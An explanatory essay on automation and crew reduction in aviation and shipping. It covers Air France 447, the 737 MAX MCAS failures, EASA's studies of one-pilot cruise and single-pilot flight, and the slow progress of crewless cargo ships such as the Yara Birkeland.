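The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the instruments were hard to interpret. The nose was high, the engines were at high power and the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The measured airspeed had become so low that the computers rejected the data that drove the stall warning, so the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning restarted, as if he had made matters worse. The two pilots' sidesticks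 also moved independently, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

The BEA found that neither copilot had been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. This matches Bainbridge's last irony almost exactly, because the automation had worked so well in cruise that nobody had thought the crew needed the practice. It then disconnected without warning, and the crew had to fly manually with a false airspeed on the display.

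Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. Those flights attracted little attention at the time. Together with the crash, they are evidence that some pilots, but not all, will manage this handover.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

At Nagoya and over the Atlantic, the automation worked roughly as its designers intended. On the 737 MAX, Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and this influenced the design of an automated function and what pilots knew about it.

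Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient A320. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher than those of earlier 737s, and at steep nose-up angles they tended to push the nose up further. The control column then felt lighter than the certification rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

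Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions. In a September 2020 report, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. Boeing later asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

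The first version of MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two kinds of sensor agreed. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the requirement for the sensors to agree, and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the sides of the nose that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS now relied on only one of them on each flight. If that vane was wrong, MCAS would push the nose down, then push it down again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

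Boeing considered this acceptable because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement within a few seconds as a runaway stabiliser, an existing type of emergency, and switch off the motor that drove it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulations had tested pilots' responses to the movement alone, without the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that a failed vane would also set off. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

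A faulty vane triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the copilot, who made weaker corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. Pilots had been told about the emergency procedure by the time an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the stabiliser motor but were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS activated again.

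Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including reliance on a single sensor, missing information in the manual, a wrongly calibrated vane and Boeing's assumptions about pilots. They noted that these assumptions followed industry guidelines, which makes the finding relevant beyond Boeing. The House committee blamed Boeing's engineering, its secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both vanes, act only once per event and never overpower the pilot. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had tried to avoid.

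Boeing did add MCAS to meet a real certification requirement. But the handling problem came from engines that Boeing had chosen to save fuel, and the company did not tell pilots about MCAS for commercial reasons. The MAX has had 0.27 fatal total losses per million departures, more than three times the rate of the 737s it replaced, although that figure is based on only these two accidents, both before the redesign.

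### What pilots correct on ordinary flights

An accident count can miss dangerous faults on flights that land safely. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same 737 MAX with the same fault. They switched off the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta. An off-duty pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and according to press reports he told them to switch it off. If the next flight had also landed safely, hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard of either flight.

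The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group tried to describe the problems that pilots handle without an accident. Observers found that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights and with bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight computer. Malfunctions occurred in more than half of the 20 major incidents, in which pilots had prevented an accident, but in only 15 per cent of the accidents.

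If the 20 per cent figure held for the 33.1 million departures that Boeing counted in 2025, crews handled malfunctions on about 6.6 million flights that year, compared with 36 accidents of all kinds. These flights can't be counted as 6.6 million prevented accidents, because most malfunctions are minor, many have a simple checklist, and a computer could deal with some of them. Pilots also spend part of their effort correcting their own and each other's mistakes, and removing the pilots would remove those mistakes. The group found very few sources that recorded successful interventions, so nobody knows how many a machine would have missed.

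The evidence on flight engineers has the same gap. The off-duty pilot on the Lion Air flight supports having a third person in the cockpit, but on Air France 447 a third pilot returned to the cockpit and could not work out what was happening. Neither case provides much evidence about having a trained engineer at his own panel for the whole flight.

Boeing's figures allow a rough comparison of two- and three-person crews on short- and medium-range jets that entered service in the 1960s. The 727, which flew with a crew of three, had 0.72 fatal total losses per million departures over its whole career. The equivalent rates were 0.77 for the DC-9, which flew with two, and 0.87 for the first 737s, which mostly flew with two. Together, the two-crew types had a rate about 14 per cent higher than the 727's, but with only 154 accidents in all, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18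 per cent lower to 58 per cent higher. The aircraft also flew for different airlines in different countries, and crew size had nothing to do with many of the accidents.

Even that comparison is impossible for later aircraft, because manufacturers removed the engineer's seat at about the same time as they introduced electronic displays and flight computers, and almost no airline flew the new cockpits with three people. Flying became much safer after the change, so other improvements more than made up for any harm from losing the engineer. But accident records cannot show whether the new cockpits would have been safer with a third person.

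## Why do airliners still have two pilots?

Once airliners no longer carried flight engineers, the next candidate for removal was one of the two pilots, but regulators have not allowed it. EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service, and US rules require at least two on every airline flight. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe's main exception is for turboprops with no more than nine passenger seats.

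Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA about two ways of flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum crew operations, or eMCO, one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other rests or sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing. In 2022 EASA commissioned a study of both, and researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres did much of the work. They reported in June 2025 that nobody could yet demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots.

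### Fewer pilots on long flights

Two pilots cannot legally stay on duty long enough for the longest flights. In the EU the basic limit is about 13 hours. For longer duties the airline adds a third or fourth pilot, so that the crew can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot could fly alone while the other rests. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such a system for the A350, which would let the airline fly long-haul routes with two pilots instead of three or four.

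Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) give the same purpose in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, defining eMCO as a way to extend flight time by letting a minimum crew rest in flight. But after reviewing an airline's costs, they expected no economic gain, because the airline would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training, and few other costs would change.

They forecast no gain because they found no plans to change the limits on flight time and assumed that regulators would leave them alone. Under the present limits, two pilots could not work longer by resting in turn, so the airline would still need the third. Assuming fixed limits is hard to reconcile with their own definition of eMCO, because eMCO cannot extend anyone's flight time unless the limits change. If they do change, the airline can save a salary or two on every long flight. The forecast is therefore poor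 evidence that the manufacturers had some motive other than cost.

Reducing pilot fatigue could be a safety reason to adopt eMCO, because fatigue is common and eMCO gives pilots more chances to sleep. Whether pilots would be less tired depends on how airlines use it. They would get extra sleep on flights that would carry two pilots anyway, but on flights that now carry three or four, that sleep would replace rest they already get, and they would spend hours alone at the controls. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether pilots would end up better rested. The manufacturers' proposal started from the automation already in the cockpit, so on present evidence eMCO is a case of technology push.

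### How the researchers tested eMCO

The researchers listed about 25 situations that a crew may face in cruise, from a routine air traffic control call to an engine failure. For each one, they asked what the second pilot contributes today and what would replace that pilot. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In both, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, recovered and then got much worse, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. In the other, a hydraulic system overheated ten minutes after the captain had left,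 and a second hydraulic system failed as he sat down again. The captains stayed awake while they were away, waiting in a briefing room or at the coffee bar.

The other experiment included sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, planned to have ten crews fly an A320 simulator twice each. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, who flew once each. The work was unpaid and began at three in the morning, and eMCO was a sensitive subject among pilots. The first officer slept in his cockpit seat while the captain flew. Two crews completed a planned rest period of two and a half hours. For the other three, the researchers ended the rest after 67 minutes by simulating the closure of the destination airport, then simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

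Neither experiment had enough crews for statistical tests. They could reveal problems but could not measure how often those problems would occur.

### Waking a sleeping pilot

People think less clearly just after they wake, a state called sleep inertia. In the research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed, it lasted up to 35 minutes. Air France 447 crashed less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected. Under eMCO, the captain might have been asleep when the autopilot disconnected, and only one pilot would have been at the controls until he reached the cockpit.

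In the A320 experiment, the crews with a newly woken pilot took the first steps against the engine fire about as quickly as the others, pressing the fire button after an average of 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9. They took longer to clear the warning (6.1 minutes compared with 2.3), but one crew accounted for much of the difference, and the researchers did not consider this step urgent. In one of the three crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

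This was a fairly mild test. The sleepers with usable data had slept for only 38 minutes on average, woke from light sleep and had about four minutes to come round before the fire. The researchers also measured mostly speed, although sleep inertia tends to affect accuracy more.

A rule that keeps the woken pilot away from the controls until he has recovered might not work in an emergency. The A350 crews' instructions barred the returning captain from taking any action or any part in decisions for 15 minutes. Captains broke the rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Several pilots called the procedure artificial, and a captain who is responsible for the flight would understandably not sit and watch.

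The pilot who stays awake may be in a worse state than the one who slept. Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots had slept only about three and a half hours beforehand and could not have coffee, so their fatigue cannot all be due to eMCO. A comparison flight at the same early hour with both pilots awake throughout would have helped to separate the causes, but Rutten and colleagues did not include one.

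Pilots' basic physical limits are also an obstacle to having one fly alone while the other rests. The researchers expected solo periods of 120 to 150 minutes, during which the pilot must stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

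### Noticing that a pilot is ill

Crews train to handle a pilot's collapse when a colleague is present, but a pilot who collapses alone might go unnoticed. The final report puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among older pilots at about one in a million, without a unit. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the probability is per hour. For pilots aged 55 to 64, the estimates range from 0.06 to 1.04 per million hours. The lower figure comes from deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population and the upper one from hospital admissions, with an adjustment for pilots' better health.

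At the upper estimate, a pilot of that age would become incapacitated in about one in 385,000 solo periods of two and a half hours. Fatal accidents are much rarer, at 0.04 per million flights for the newest generation of jets. Assuming one such solo period per flight, these incapacitations would double that rate if one in 65 ended in a fatal crash. At the lower estimate, about one in four would have to. The resting pilot and the aircraft's systems would therefore need to handle incapacitations quite reliably, though not perfectly.

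Partial or subtle incapacitation, such as confusion or severe drowsiness, appears to be far more common than sudden collapse. The researchers surveyed pilots through airlines and unions in late 2023 and kept 6,300 responses. On average, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, about 2,000 times the upper estimate for sudden collapse. The researchers did not define the term, the answers probably include many cases of ordinary tiredness, and the pilots who responded may not be typical. But each of these cases was noticed because a second pilot was in the cockpit.

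Rutten and colleagues wanted a system that could detect incapacitation as quickly as a human colleague, who takes about 90 seconds on average. That benchmark comes from a single simulator study in 1971, in which pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a subtly incapacitated colleague. Rutten and colleagues found no device that reliably met even this undemanding standard. Eye trackers can fail in poor light or if the pilot wears sunglasses. A system that monitors button presses is of limited use in cruise, when the pilot may have no reason to press any for a long time. Sensitive medical sensors raise false alarms, and under eMCO each false alarm could wake the other pilot. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might find a collapsed pilot almost 15 minutes late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

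### Flying without a cross-check

Two pilots also catch each other's mistakes. During the medical emergency in the A350 simulator, one pilot flying alone chose to divert to Lisbon, overlooking the notice that it was closed. He found the error only when he went through the decision with the captain. In another run, the lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the hydraulic failure. He recovered because a warning alerted him to the mistake, as a second pilot might have done.

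In the same experiment, every pilot completed the hydraulic checklist correctly while working alone. Most rated the mental demand as high, with a median of 7.9 out of 10, but the ratings ranged from zero to the maximum. Pilots credited the A350's automation and said the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

Software can check some predictable actions, such as whether a pilot is about to shut down the wrong engine, but it can't yet check every judgement about weather, airports and sick passengers. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that made up for a missing second pilot.

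The pilot flying alone must also decide when to ask for help. Five of the nine pilots woke the captain only after a doctor on board had called for an immediate landing. One pilot said operational pressure was the main reason for not doing so straight away. Participants feared this pressure would grow if regulators relaxed the flight-time limits, the rule change that would make eMCO profitable. If a solo period was cut short, a flight planned around it might be unable to reach its destination legally, so waking a colleague could mean diverting the aircraft. This would give pilots a reason to wait too long before calling for help.

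### What "not demonstrated" means

Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, support briefings and help with failures, but did not supply details of key systems. The researchers wrote that, for this reason, they could not estimate how effective the systems would be in several situations. They were in effect comparing two pilots in a familiar cockpit with one pilot in a cockpit they knew only partly.

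The experiments could not answer the question either. In the A350 simulator, no crew faced the same emergencies with both pilots on duty throughout, so nobody knows how many of the errors a normal crew would also have made.

NASA and the FAA had made a more direct comparison, like the one ALPA requested in vain during the dispute over flight engineers. In *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, Bailey and colleagues (2017) had 36 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737-800 simulator in three arrangements: with two pilots, with one pilot resting for part of the flight, and with one pilot alone. Workload was significantly higher for a pilot alone than for a crew of two, and the pilots rated safety and performance significantly lower, but they overcame the simulated failures in every arrangement. Both opponents and supporters of single-pilot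 flying can therefore cite the study. An experiment of this size cannot show whether a lone pilot would lose the aircraft once in a thousand such failures or once in a million.

The final report concludes that equivalence between eMCO and normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated". The researchers found specific weaknesses, above all that existing monitors are slower and less accurate than a colleague, which give reason to expect more risk with today's equipment. They did not find that eMCO would cause more accidents, or estimate how many it might cause or prevent. A better-rested pilot at landing could offset some of the risk, but nobody has measured the benefit. The 1981 Task Force also had inconclusive data, but its data came from millions of flights by two-person crews, while eMCO has no record in airline service.

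### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot operation is a bigger change because there is no second pilot resting on board who could take over. Regulators already certify some small business jets for one pilot, but they accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people are on board. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

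An airline could try to replace the second pilot with a trained member of the cabin crew, with automation or with someone on the ground. The cabin crew member would have to stay in practice. An operator on the ground who helped one flight from start to finish would save no money, since the airline would still pay two people. An operator who watched several flights would be cheaper, but might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded, and would depend on a secure radio link.

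If the only pilot collapses during take-off or landing, a computer has to take over almost at once. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft must in practice be able to fly itself, including choosing an airport and landing there. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. Bainbridge warned about these tasks in 1983, and a single pilot would have no colleague to share them with.

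### The manufacturers and the unions

The manufacturers' best argument is that eMCO extends something airlines already do. European guidance lets one pilot nap in his seat during cruise for up to 45 minutes, plus 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. Pilots are also briefly alone when the other goes to the toilet. Cruise is usually quiet, the autopilot does most of the flying, and under eMCO the second pilot is still on board. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed design aims that match many of the researchers' concerns, including managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, limiting errors and allowing a safe toilet break. But the company had not given the researchers details of how it would achieve these aims, and a solo period of two and a half hours is more than three times as long as the longest permitted nap.

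Pilots' unions oppose both concepts. ALPA set out its case in a 2019 white paper, *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. In 2023, ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation formed a coalition against smaller crews. They argue that two pilots share the work, check each other and can take over from each other, and that the push for smaller crews is about money. The EASA study supports much of what they say about cross-checking and fatigue.

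They can also point to Germanwings flight 9525, whose copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit in 2015 and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing 150 people. Having two pilots on board did not prevent the crash because one of them was alone at the controls, and eMCO would make that situation routine. A system that stopped a lone pilot from doing this would need to be able to override him, which raises the problems of the 737 MAX again.

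The unions also have an interest, because airlines would need fewer pilots if long-haul flights needed two instead of three or four, and the remaining pilots would spend more of their working time alone. However, only the manufacturers can supply the missing technical details.

### EASA's smart cockpit

EASA said it had expected this result, since it had already made clear that eMCO would need changes to the cockpit. Its rulemaking task still aims to produce rules allowing eMCO flights that are at least as safe as today's. In the 2025 edition of its safety plan, however, EASA turned to developing and evaluating new cockpit technology for crews of two. In the longer term, it envisions a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and guard against security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews only if this equipment demonstrably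 improves safety in normal two-pilot flying.

That order, with assistance before replacement, would also allow some of the missing evidence to be collected while both pilots remain in the cockpit. An airline could run a drowsiness monitor on thousands of ordinary flights and record whether the monitor or the other pilot detected a problem first, and how often the monitor was wrong. Cross-checking is harder to study this way because one pilot may correct the other's mistake before it becomes dangerous, even if the software misses it. Researchers would have to record the pilots' corrections before they could say how many of those mistakes the software would have caught.

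## Has anyone shown that crewless ships would be safer?

On the open sea, an autopilot can already use satellite positions to follow a plotted route to within a few metres, but an officer still keeps watch on the bridge. A crewless ship would replace that officer with software, someone in a control room ashore, or both.

Nobody has shown that removing crews would make shipping safer. The usual argument relies on accident statistics that leave out the accidents crews prevent. The best-known autonomous cargo ship has sailed with a crew since it entered service. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards ships that people supervise or support remotely. Kei is a vice president of ABS, which sets technical standards for ships and certifies them.

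### Why owners want ships without crews

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which helps to develop crewless ships, gives the main reasons for building them in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. A ship without living quarters can be smaller and use less energy. One team ashore can oversee several ships, which cuts costs and eases the shortage of officers. Working ashore also suits family life, so more people might want the job. The article cites a 2021 industry forecast of a worldwide shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026. It does not list safety among the advantages, although the Norwegian technology company Kongsberg claims that moving engineers ashore can make ships safer.

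Most of the savings depend on having fewer people per ship, whether they work aboard or ashore. SINTEF's researcher says ships must become more independent so that one crew can oversee several. Any safety assessment therefore has to cover an operator watching several ships.

The environmental benefit varies with the kind of ship. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that surveys the seabed, does work that used to need a large offshore ship. SINTEF estimates that this cuts emissions by 90 per cent and crew by 75 per cent. A cargo ship still has to carry its cargo, so SINTEF does not expect remote operation alone to reduce its emissions nearly as much.

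Owners could base one safety argument on a measured need. An Oxford University study of British deaths at work between 1976 and 1995 ranked seafaring as the second most dangerous occupation, after fishing. Most of the danger came from slips, trips and falls among heavy equipment on a moving deck, and seafarers seldom died because their ship sank. Removing the crew would prevent these accidents even if software navigated no better than an officer, but the benefit would be smaller if people still had to board the ship to moor, maintain and repair it. The argument also doesn't address the safety of people on other ships.

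### A lone officer at night

Shipping companies have already tried to remove one person from the bridge. International rules let the officer on watch be the only lookout in daylight, if visibility and traffic allow, but require a separate lookout at night. In the 1990s several governments let ships sail at night with the officer alone, under trial guidelines from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Better radar and bridge alarms had made this plausible, and owners would need fewer seamen.

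IMO's member governments ended the trials in the late 1990s without agreeing that a lone officer was as safe as an officer with a lookout, so the night-time lookout rule stayed. Supporters of one-pilot cruise flight had likewise not persuaded regulators in 2025 that it was safe.

Some ships sailed with only one person on the bridge. In 2004 the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed about ten years of accidents and found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. In May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten ran aground outside Trondheim, and the officer on watch had reportedly fallen asleep. Ships carry an alarm that sounds if the officer stops responding, but a SINTEF presentation quotes the police as saying that the NCL Salten's alarm was not switched on.

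Both sides can cite these accidents. Software does not fall asleep, so an automated ship might not have run aground. But a second person or a working alarm might have woken the officer, and an alarm would have been far cheaper than an automated ship. Investigators will attribute such an accident to human error even if the owner had left one exhausted person to do the work of two. Cutting a crew can therefore add to the statistics that people later cite as a reason to remove the rest of it.

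### What the human-error figures show

Supporters of crewless ships often say that 70 to 90 per cent of accidents at sea involve human error, and some infer that removing the crew would prevent most of them. B. S. Dhillon's *Human Reliability and Error in Transportation Systems* (2007) collects several of the studies behind these percentages. One attributed 62 per cent of 6,091 major insurance claims to human error. Others found that it contributed to 84 to 88 per cent of tanker accidents and 89 to 96 per cent of collisions, and a Dutch study found it in 96 of 100 accidents.

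How often investigators find human error depends on how far back they look. Marine insurers attributed about half of the ship losses between 2012 and 2016 to weather, a fifth to grounding, a tenth each to fire or explosion and to machinery failure, and a twentieth to collision. Their figures have no category for human error. But someone decided to sail into the weather or didn't notice the rocks, so an investigator who keeps asking why will nearly always trace the loss to a person. That person may be a designer or a manager ashore. Many safety researchers no longer treat human error as a cause and instead regard it as a result of poor design, planning or procedures.

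An automated ship would still depend on programmers, maintenance staff and remote operators, who can all make mistakes. A collision may also result from an error on the other ship. A crewless ship can try to avoid the collision, but it cannot prevent that error. So even if 80 per cent of accidents involve human error, removing the crew's errors would reduce accidents by less than 80 per cent.

In many of these accidents, a safeguard could have helped without removing the crew. On a calm, clear summer afternoon in 2015, the cargo ship Daroja and the fuel barge Erin Wood converged for almost two hours off the east coast of Scotland and then collided. UK investigators concluded that neither had kept a proper lookout. Both had radar and received each other's position by radio. The equipment could in principle have calculated that their courses would meet, so a good alarm might have been enough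 to prevent the collision. But officers often switch alarms off because so many are false. This gives owners a reason to fit better alarms, and some reason to let the ship change course slightly by itself if nobody responds.

Automation of this kind has probably prevented many accidents already. The number of ships above 500 gross tonnage lost each year fell from 225 in 1980 to 150 in 1996 and 33 in 2016, while the world's fleet grew. Better navigation equipment explains part of this decline, which happened with crews aboard. Since crewed ships already have this benefit, a crewless ship has to be safer than a modern ship with the same equipment and an officer aboard.

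### The accidents that crews prevent

In 1991 the tanker Tarnfjord was carrying 20,000 tonnes of gas oil through a winding channel in a Scandinavian archipelago. As it met the ferry Wellamo, which had almost 1,000 people aboard, the tanker's captain ordered a turn to starboard. The rudder went to port instead, and the tanker began to swing across the ferry's path, a few hundred metres ahead of it.

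The captain put the engine into reverse, saw that this wouldn't stop the turn, and radioed the ferry that the steering had failed and they should pass on the other side. The ferry's captain immediately turned a full circle to starboard. The ships passed 20 to 30 metres apart. Sweden's accident investigators calculated that if the ferry had reacted 30 to 60 seconds later, it could not have avoided ramming the tanker amidships.

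This near-collision led to an investigation report, which is unusual when a collision is avoided. An automated tanker might have detected the fault sooner and reversed its engine faster. But it would also have needed a way to tell the ferry what was wrong and agree with it on what to do. A remote operator who was looking at another ship could easily have used up the 30 seconds.

Nancy Leveson's textbook *Safeware* (1995) reports a US Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies. Crews recovered from 659 of them, or about 97 per cent, with only 10 pilot errors. Writers on ship safety have since cited the figure, but it isn't an estimate for merchant ships because it comes from military aircraft flown more than 30 years ago. It also doesn't show how many of the emergencies a computer could have handled.

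The earlier example of a million voyages compared the accidents automation removes with the ones it fails to prevent. New equipment also causes accidents, so the total falls only if the accidents automation removes outnumber both the ones it fails to prevent and the ones it adds.

Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year with crews aboard, and the crews prevent another 400. Automation would prevent 60 of the 100, but it would fail to prevent 15 per cent of the 400, which is another 60. New kinds of accident would add 5, bringing the total to 105 a year.

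100 − 60 + 60 + 5 = 105

The fleet ends up with slightly more accidents than before, even though the automation removed most of the old ones and handled 85 per cent of the situations crews used to handle. In this example, the fleet would break even if the automation missed 13.75 per cent of those situations. If it missed 5 per cent, the total would fall to 65 accidents, and if it missed 25 per cent, the total would rise to 145.

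The answer depends just as much on how many accidents crews now prevent. With the same 15 per cent of misses, the total would be 60 if crews prevented only 100 accidents a year, and 195 if they prevented 1,000. Human-error percentages help to estimate only the 60 accidents that automation removes, and shipping has almost no statistics on the accidents crews prevent. The arithmetic also gives every accident equal weight, although a collision between a tanker and a ferry is far worse than a scraped quay.

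Some of the new kinds of accident have already happened on crewed ships. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket after the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and over more than a day the ship drifted some 17 miles off course while its officers trusted the display. US investigators cited the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge. A crewless ship with the same fault would also have needed an independent way to check its position. Remote control adds other hazards, such as a lost radio link, a hacked control system or a rushed handover to an operator ashore.

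### The Yara Birkeland

The Norwegian fertiliser company Yara ordered the best-known autonomous cargo ship, the 120-container Yara Birkeland, in 2017. Kongsberg, which supplied the control systems, announced that the ship would start sailing in late 2018, with a crew at first, between Yara's plant at Porsgrunn and the ports of Brevik and Larvik. According to Maritime Business World (2020), the ship was originally meant to operate autonomously by 2020.

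Kongsberg's announcement gave two main reasons for building the Yara Birkeland. It would run on batteries, and it would take up to 40,000 lorry journeys a year off roads through populated areas, which would cut emissions and make the roads safer. The road-safety argument is reasonable, but both it and the emissions argument support moving containers by battery-powered ship, with or without a crew. A ship with an officer on the bridge replaces just as many lorries, and the Yara Birkeland has operated this way since it entered service in 2022. Neither reason involves a safety problem caused by the crew.

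The planned date for sailing without a crew kept slipping. By early 2020 it was 2022, and in May 2020 Yara paused the project, citing the pandemic. Splash247's *Yara Birkeland tipped to launch late next year* (2020) reported that the underlying difficulty was on land, and that Yara admitted it had underestimated how hard it would be to automate the operations around the ship. About 18 months after the ship entered service, the project manager said the goal was to sail autonomously within two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* ("Yara Birkeland still sails with a crew").

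Meanwhile, Kongsberg reported that the crew had shrunk from five people to three and would fall to two once a technician moved ashore. The law still required people on the bridge. At about the same stage, Yara reported that the ship could leave the quay, cross to Brevik and dock by itself while a navigator watched. People still tied it up by hand, and engineers were testing robotic arms for the job.

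The next post removed was the chief engineer's. Kongsberg pointed out that the job was already largely monitoring automatic systems, and proposed that one engineer ashore look after three ships. The other two are the Marit and the Therese, electric vessels that carry goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery company ASKO. Ship Technology reported that the crews on the ASKO ships had already fallen from six to three.

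Massterly, a company set up by Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen to run such vessels, began the engineer project in November 2024, according to Advanced Maritime Technology Expo's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026). It received approval to supervise one ship from shore in July 2025 and two in October. On the first shift with all three ships, at the start of a trial in February 2026, the technician ashore worked with bridge teams aboard each, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

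By June 2026, SINTEF had reported that three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard. The Marit still carried two people pending final approval, and the next aim was to move the navigator ashore, then the captain. So the Yara Birkeland no longer carried an engineer but still had its bridge team, six years after it was originally due to be autonomous and nine years after it was ordered.

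The delay doesn't show that crewless ships are unsafe. Removing one job at a time, with other people still aboard to notice problems, is a sensible way to learn. But the milestones the companies publicise are mostly approvals and crew sizes. A safety case would need evidence of how often the navigator had to take over, what would have happened otherwise, and whether the engineer ashore noticed faults as quickly as an engineer on board.

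### Other trials in Norway and Japan

Several projects have shown that ships can navigate by themselves under supervision. gCaptain reported that a fish-farm support vessel in Norway completed an autonomous voyage as part of AUTOSHIP, a European research project. In May 2026 SINTEF and Kongsberg demonstrated in the Oslofjord that a team ashore could manage several ships as one fleet. The team normally sees only the most important information about each ship. If one has a problem, an alert sounds and the screens change to show full information about that ship. If several have problems at once, another remote team takes over some of them.

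That arrangement deals with overload, but the second team needs time to work out what is happening on a ship it was not watching. The crews of the Tarnfjord and the Wellamo did not have that time. A demonstration can show that the handover works when the organisers expect it, but they would need many unannounced handovers, in bad weather and heavy traffic, to estimate how often it fails.

Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme produced one of the most impressive results. In early 2022 the container ship Suzaku made a round trip of about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay, one of the world's busiest waterways, with a crew aboard as a precaution. The system reportedly navigated for about 99 per cent of the 40 or so hours and carried out more than a hundred manoeuvres to avoid other ships. The remaining 1 per cent, roughly 24 minutes, would matter more than all the rest if the crew took over because the ship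 was heading for trouble, but hardly at all if they did so for convenience.

The programme's second stage uses four ships and two control centres. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, it aims to lay the technical, regulatory and operational foundations for commercial use. That is a reasonable aim for engineers, but it concerns how to introduce crewless ships and rests on the assumption that they are worth having.

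IMO (2026) says that a growing number of crewless and remotely operated ships are completing successful trials. So far these trials show that the technology can work, but they involve far too few ships to show that it is safer. In 2016 the world lost 33 larger ships from a fleet of tens of thousands, or very roughly one in a thousand. Three autonomous ships with ten times that annual risk would still have about a three-in-four chance of sailing for ten years without a loss.

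### What ship's officers think

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*, in Norwegian SciTech News, calls the study the largest of its kind and lists the 12 concerns they identified. Officers wanted reliable equipment, backup systems, and people aboard who could take manual control. They asked who would maintain the machinery, who would evacuate the passengers, and how a ship would cope with a total loss of power. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in four-metre waves unless it took the same bad-weather route as crewed ships.

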